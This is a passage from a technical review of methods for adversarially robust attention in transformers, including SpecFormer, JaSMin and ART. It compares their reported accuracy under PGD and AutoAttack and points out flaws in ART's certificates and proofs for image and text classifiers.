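Even taken at face value, LipShiFT's results are well below those of other networks without attention. With 49 million parameters and synthetic training images, LipShiFT certifies 65.2% of CIFAR-10, while a LiResNet of the same size certifies 78.1%. LipNeXt certifies 71.2% even without synthetic images. LipShiFT's mixing pattern is the same for every image, so its certificates are evidence of what a transformer-like layout can do without attention, not of what attention itself can do.

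### Penalising weight norms

*SpecFormer* (2024) keeps ordinary attention and adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is the sum of the squared spectral norms of the query, key and value matrices over all heads and layers. Smaller norms lower the theoretical bound on each attention layer, but the penalty doesn't force them below any fixed value.

The penalty also leaves out the output matrix that combines the heads. Dividing a value matrix by ten and multiplying the matching block of the output matrix by ten leaves the layer's output unchanged but reduces the value matrix's part of the penalty a hundredfold. Training could therefore lower the penalty without making the network less sensitive to its input.

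SpecFormer did better than the Lipschitz replacements in Bouri and colleagues' tests. On the small vision transformer from the table above, it raised accuracy under two-step PGD from 22.4% to 29.5%, and clean accuracy from 87.1% to 88.5%. On ConViT, a transformer with some convolution-like features, it made almost no difference.

### Penalising the softmax Jacobian

JaSMin, a penalty from Yudin and colleagues, acts directly on the attention weights. It uses the logarithm of p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), their estimate of the softmax Jacobian's norm, where p₁ and p₂ are a token's two largest attention weights. The penalty takes either the maximum or the average over each head's tokens, then sums the results over all heads and layers.

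The estimate is small when attention is nearly uniform, so that each token has little weight, and when it is nearly one-hot, with almost all the weight on one token. For example, if the estimate is below 0.09, the largest weight must be below 0.1 or above 0.9.

Attention at either extreme, uniform or one-hot, can harm the model. Uniform attention gives every token the same average, so tokens become harder to tell apart from layer to layer, which is called oversmoothing. Yudin and colleagues associate one-hot attention with growing gradients and unstable training. If all tokens attend to the same token, one-hot attention also raises the norm of the attention matrix, another term in their bound.

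A second version of JaSMin avoids the one-hot extreme. Its penalty compares the estimate with the same expression for the k-th and next largest weights, and is lowest when the k largest weights are equal. For k = 10, equal weights guarantee a softmax norm of at most 0.113. On CIFAR-100, training with JaSMin made the attention maps visibly flatter.

Yudin and colleagues tested both penalties on ViT-B, starting from weights pre-trained on ImageNet. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 2/255.

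| Dataset | Penalty | Clean | PGD, four steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 98.6% | 45.5% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SpecFormer | 98.4% | 47.5% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | JaSMin, largest value | 96.7% | 45.0% | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | JaSMin, k = 10, largest value | 98.2% | 51.6% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 90.9% | 26.9% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SpecFormer | 90.0% | 27.6% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | JaSMin, average | 89.0% | 33.3% | 4.2% |

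The penalties lower clean accuracy by at most about two points, and JaSMin usually helps more than SpecFormer against PGD. Under AutoAttack, all of these networks still misclassify more than 95% of images. BRONet, the network of orthogonal layers, kept 68.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at the same limit.

A low penalty also doesn't certify robustness, because the penalty measures attention only at the training inputs, not throughout a ball around each one.

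### Penalising every derivative

Bouri and colleagues' method, ART, penalises each entry of the attention layer's Jacobian separately. It uses interval arithmetic to bound the size of each derivative over a set of inputs, then adds up these bounds. The separate bounds contain more information than a single Lipschitz constant, since some input values may matter far more than others.

In reported tests, ART raised the small vision transformer's accuracy under two-step PGD from 22.4% to 48.3% and lowered its clean accuracy by two points. It also raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB film reviews under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, from 10.3% to 85.3%, with almost no loss on unaltered reviews.

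Several details make these figures hard to accept as they stand:

- **Computation:** for one BERT head and 256 tokens, the table of limits has about 3.2 billion entries. Training took only 1% longer than normal, so the code probably uses a much cheaper approximation.
- **Size of the limits:** in one layer of a vision transformer, the sum of the limits fell from 833 to 0.04. If these limits are valid, raising every input value by 1 changes all the layer's outputs by a combined total of at most 0.04. Either attention has almost stopped responding to the image, or the output matrix, which the penalty leaves out, restores the scale.
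- **Clean accuracy:** ConViT with ART reached 85.7% on CIFAR-100, 21 points above the ordinary version. A penalty on sensitivity is unlikely to explain such a gain, so the training runs may have differed in other ways.

Bouri and colleagues tested their image classifiers with two steps of PGD but did not run AutoAttack. Little of JaSMin's advantage remained under AutoAttack, so the PGD results are weak evidence of robustness.

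### What a certificate means for text

An attacker can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a word with another, so Lipschitz certificates for text measure distances between embeddings, the vectors that represent word pieces. If a replacement's embedding lies within the certified radius of the original's, the swap cannot change the prediction.

Checking every possible swap is easy when only one word can change but quickly becomes impossible when several can. With 50 candidates for each of ten words, there are about 10¹⁷ possible texts. A certificate covers all of them at once if their embeddings are close enough to the original's. In the Euclidean norm, a radius of 1 allows one swap of length 1 or a hundred swaps of length 0.1. The text attacks in Bouri and colleagues' tests could change up to 40% of the words. In a 256-token text, that is 102 tokens, and swapping them all moves the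 embedding about ten times as far as a typical single swap.

The radius also depends on the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying every embedding by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the predictions unchanged and makes every certified radius ten times larger, but the certificates cover no additional words. A useful report of certified accuracy for text would therefore include the number of real word substitutions that fit within the radius. The certificate would still not cover inserted or deleted words, or typos that split a word into more tokens, because these change the number of tokens in the text.

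Bouri and colleagues report that ART certifies 99.4% of IMDB reviews at an embedding radius of 0.1 and 93.8% at a radius of 1. These figures count all predictions that stay the same, correct or not, so they can exceed the model's accuracy of 91.9%. The certificates are not valid, because the calculation approximates the sensitivity instead of bounding it and the proof has two gaps.

The proof limits how far the predicted class's score can fall but ignores any rise in the runner-up's score. Suppose the scores are 5 and 3. If the first falls by 1.5 and the second rises by 1.5, the prediction changes, although the predicted class's score has fallen by less than the margin of 2. The proof also assumes that the input affects the scores only through the output of one attention layer. In BERT, the input also affects them through residual connections that bypass attention.

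Bouri and colleagues illustrate their certificates by plotting synonyms of "fantastic" on a plane, with circles for radii from 0.3 to 1. The plane is a two-dimensional projection of BERT's embedding space, and a projection can shrink distances between points but never increase them. A synonym inside a circle may therefore lie outside the certified radius in the full space.
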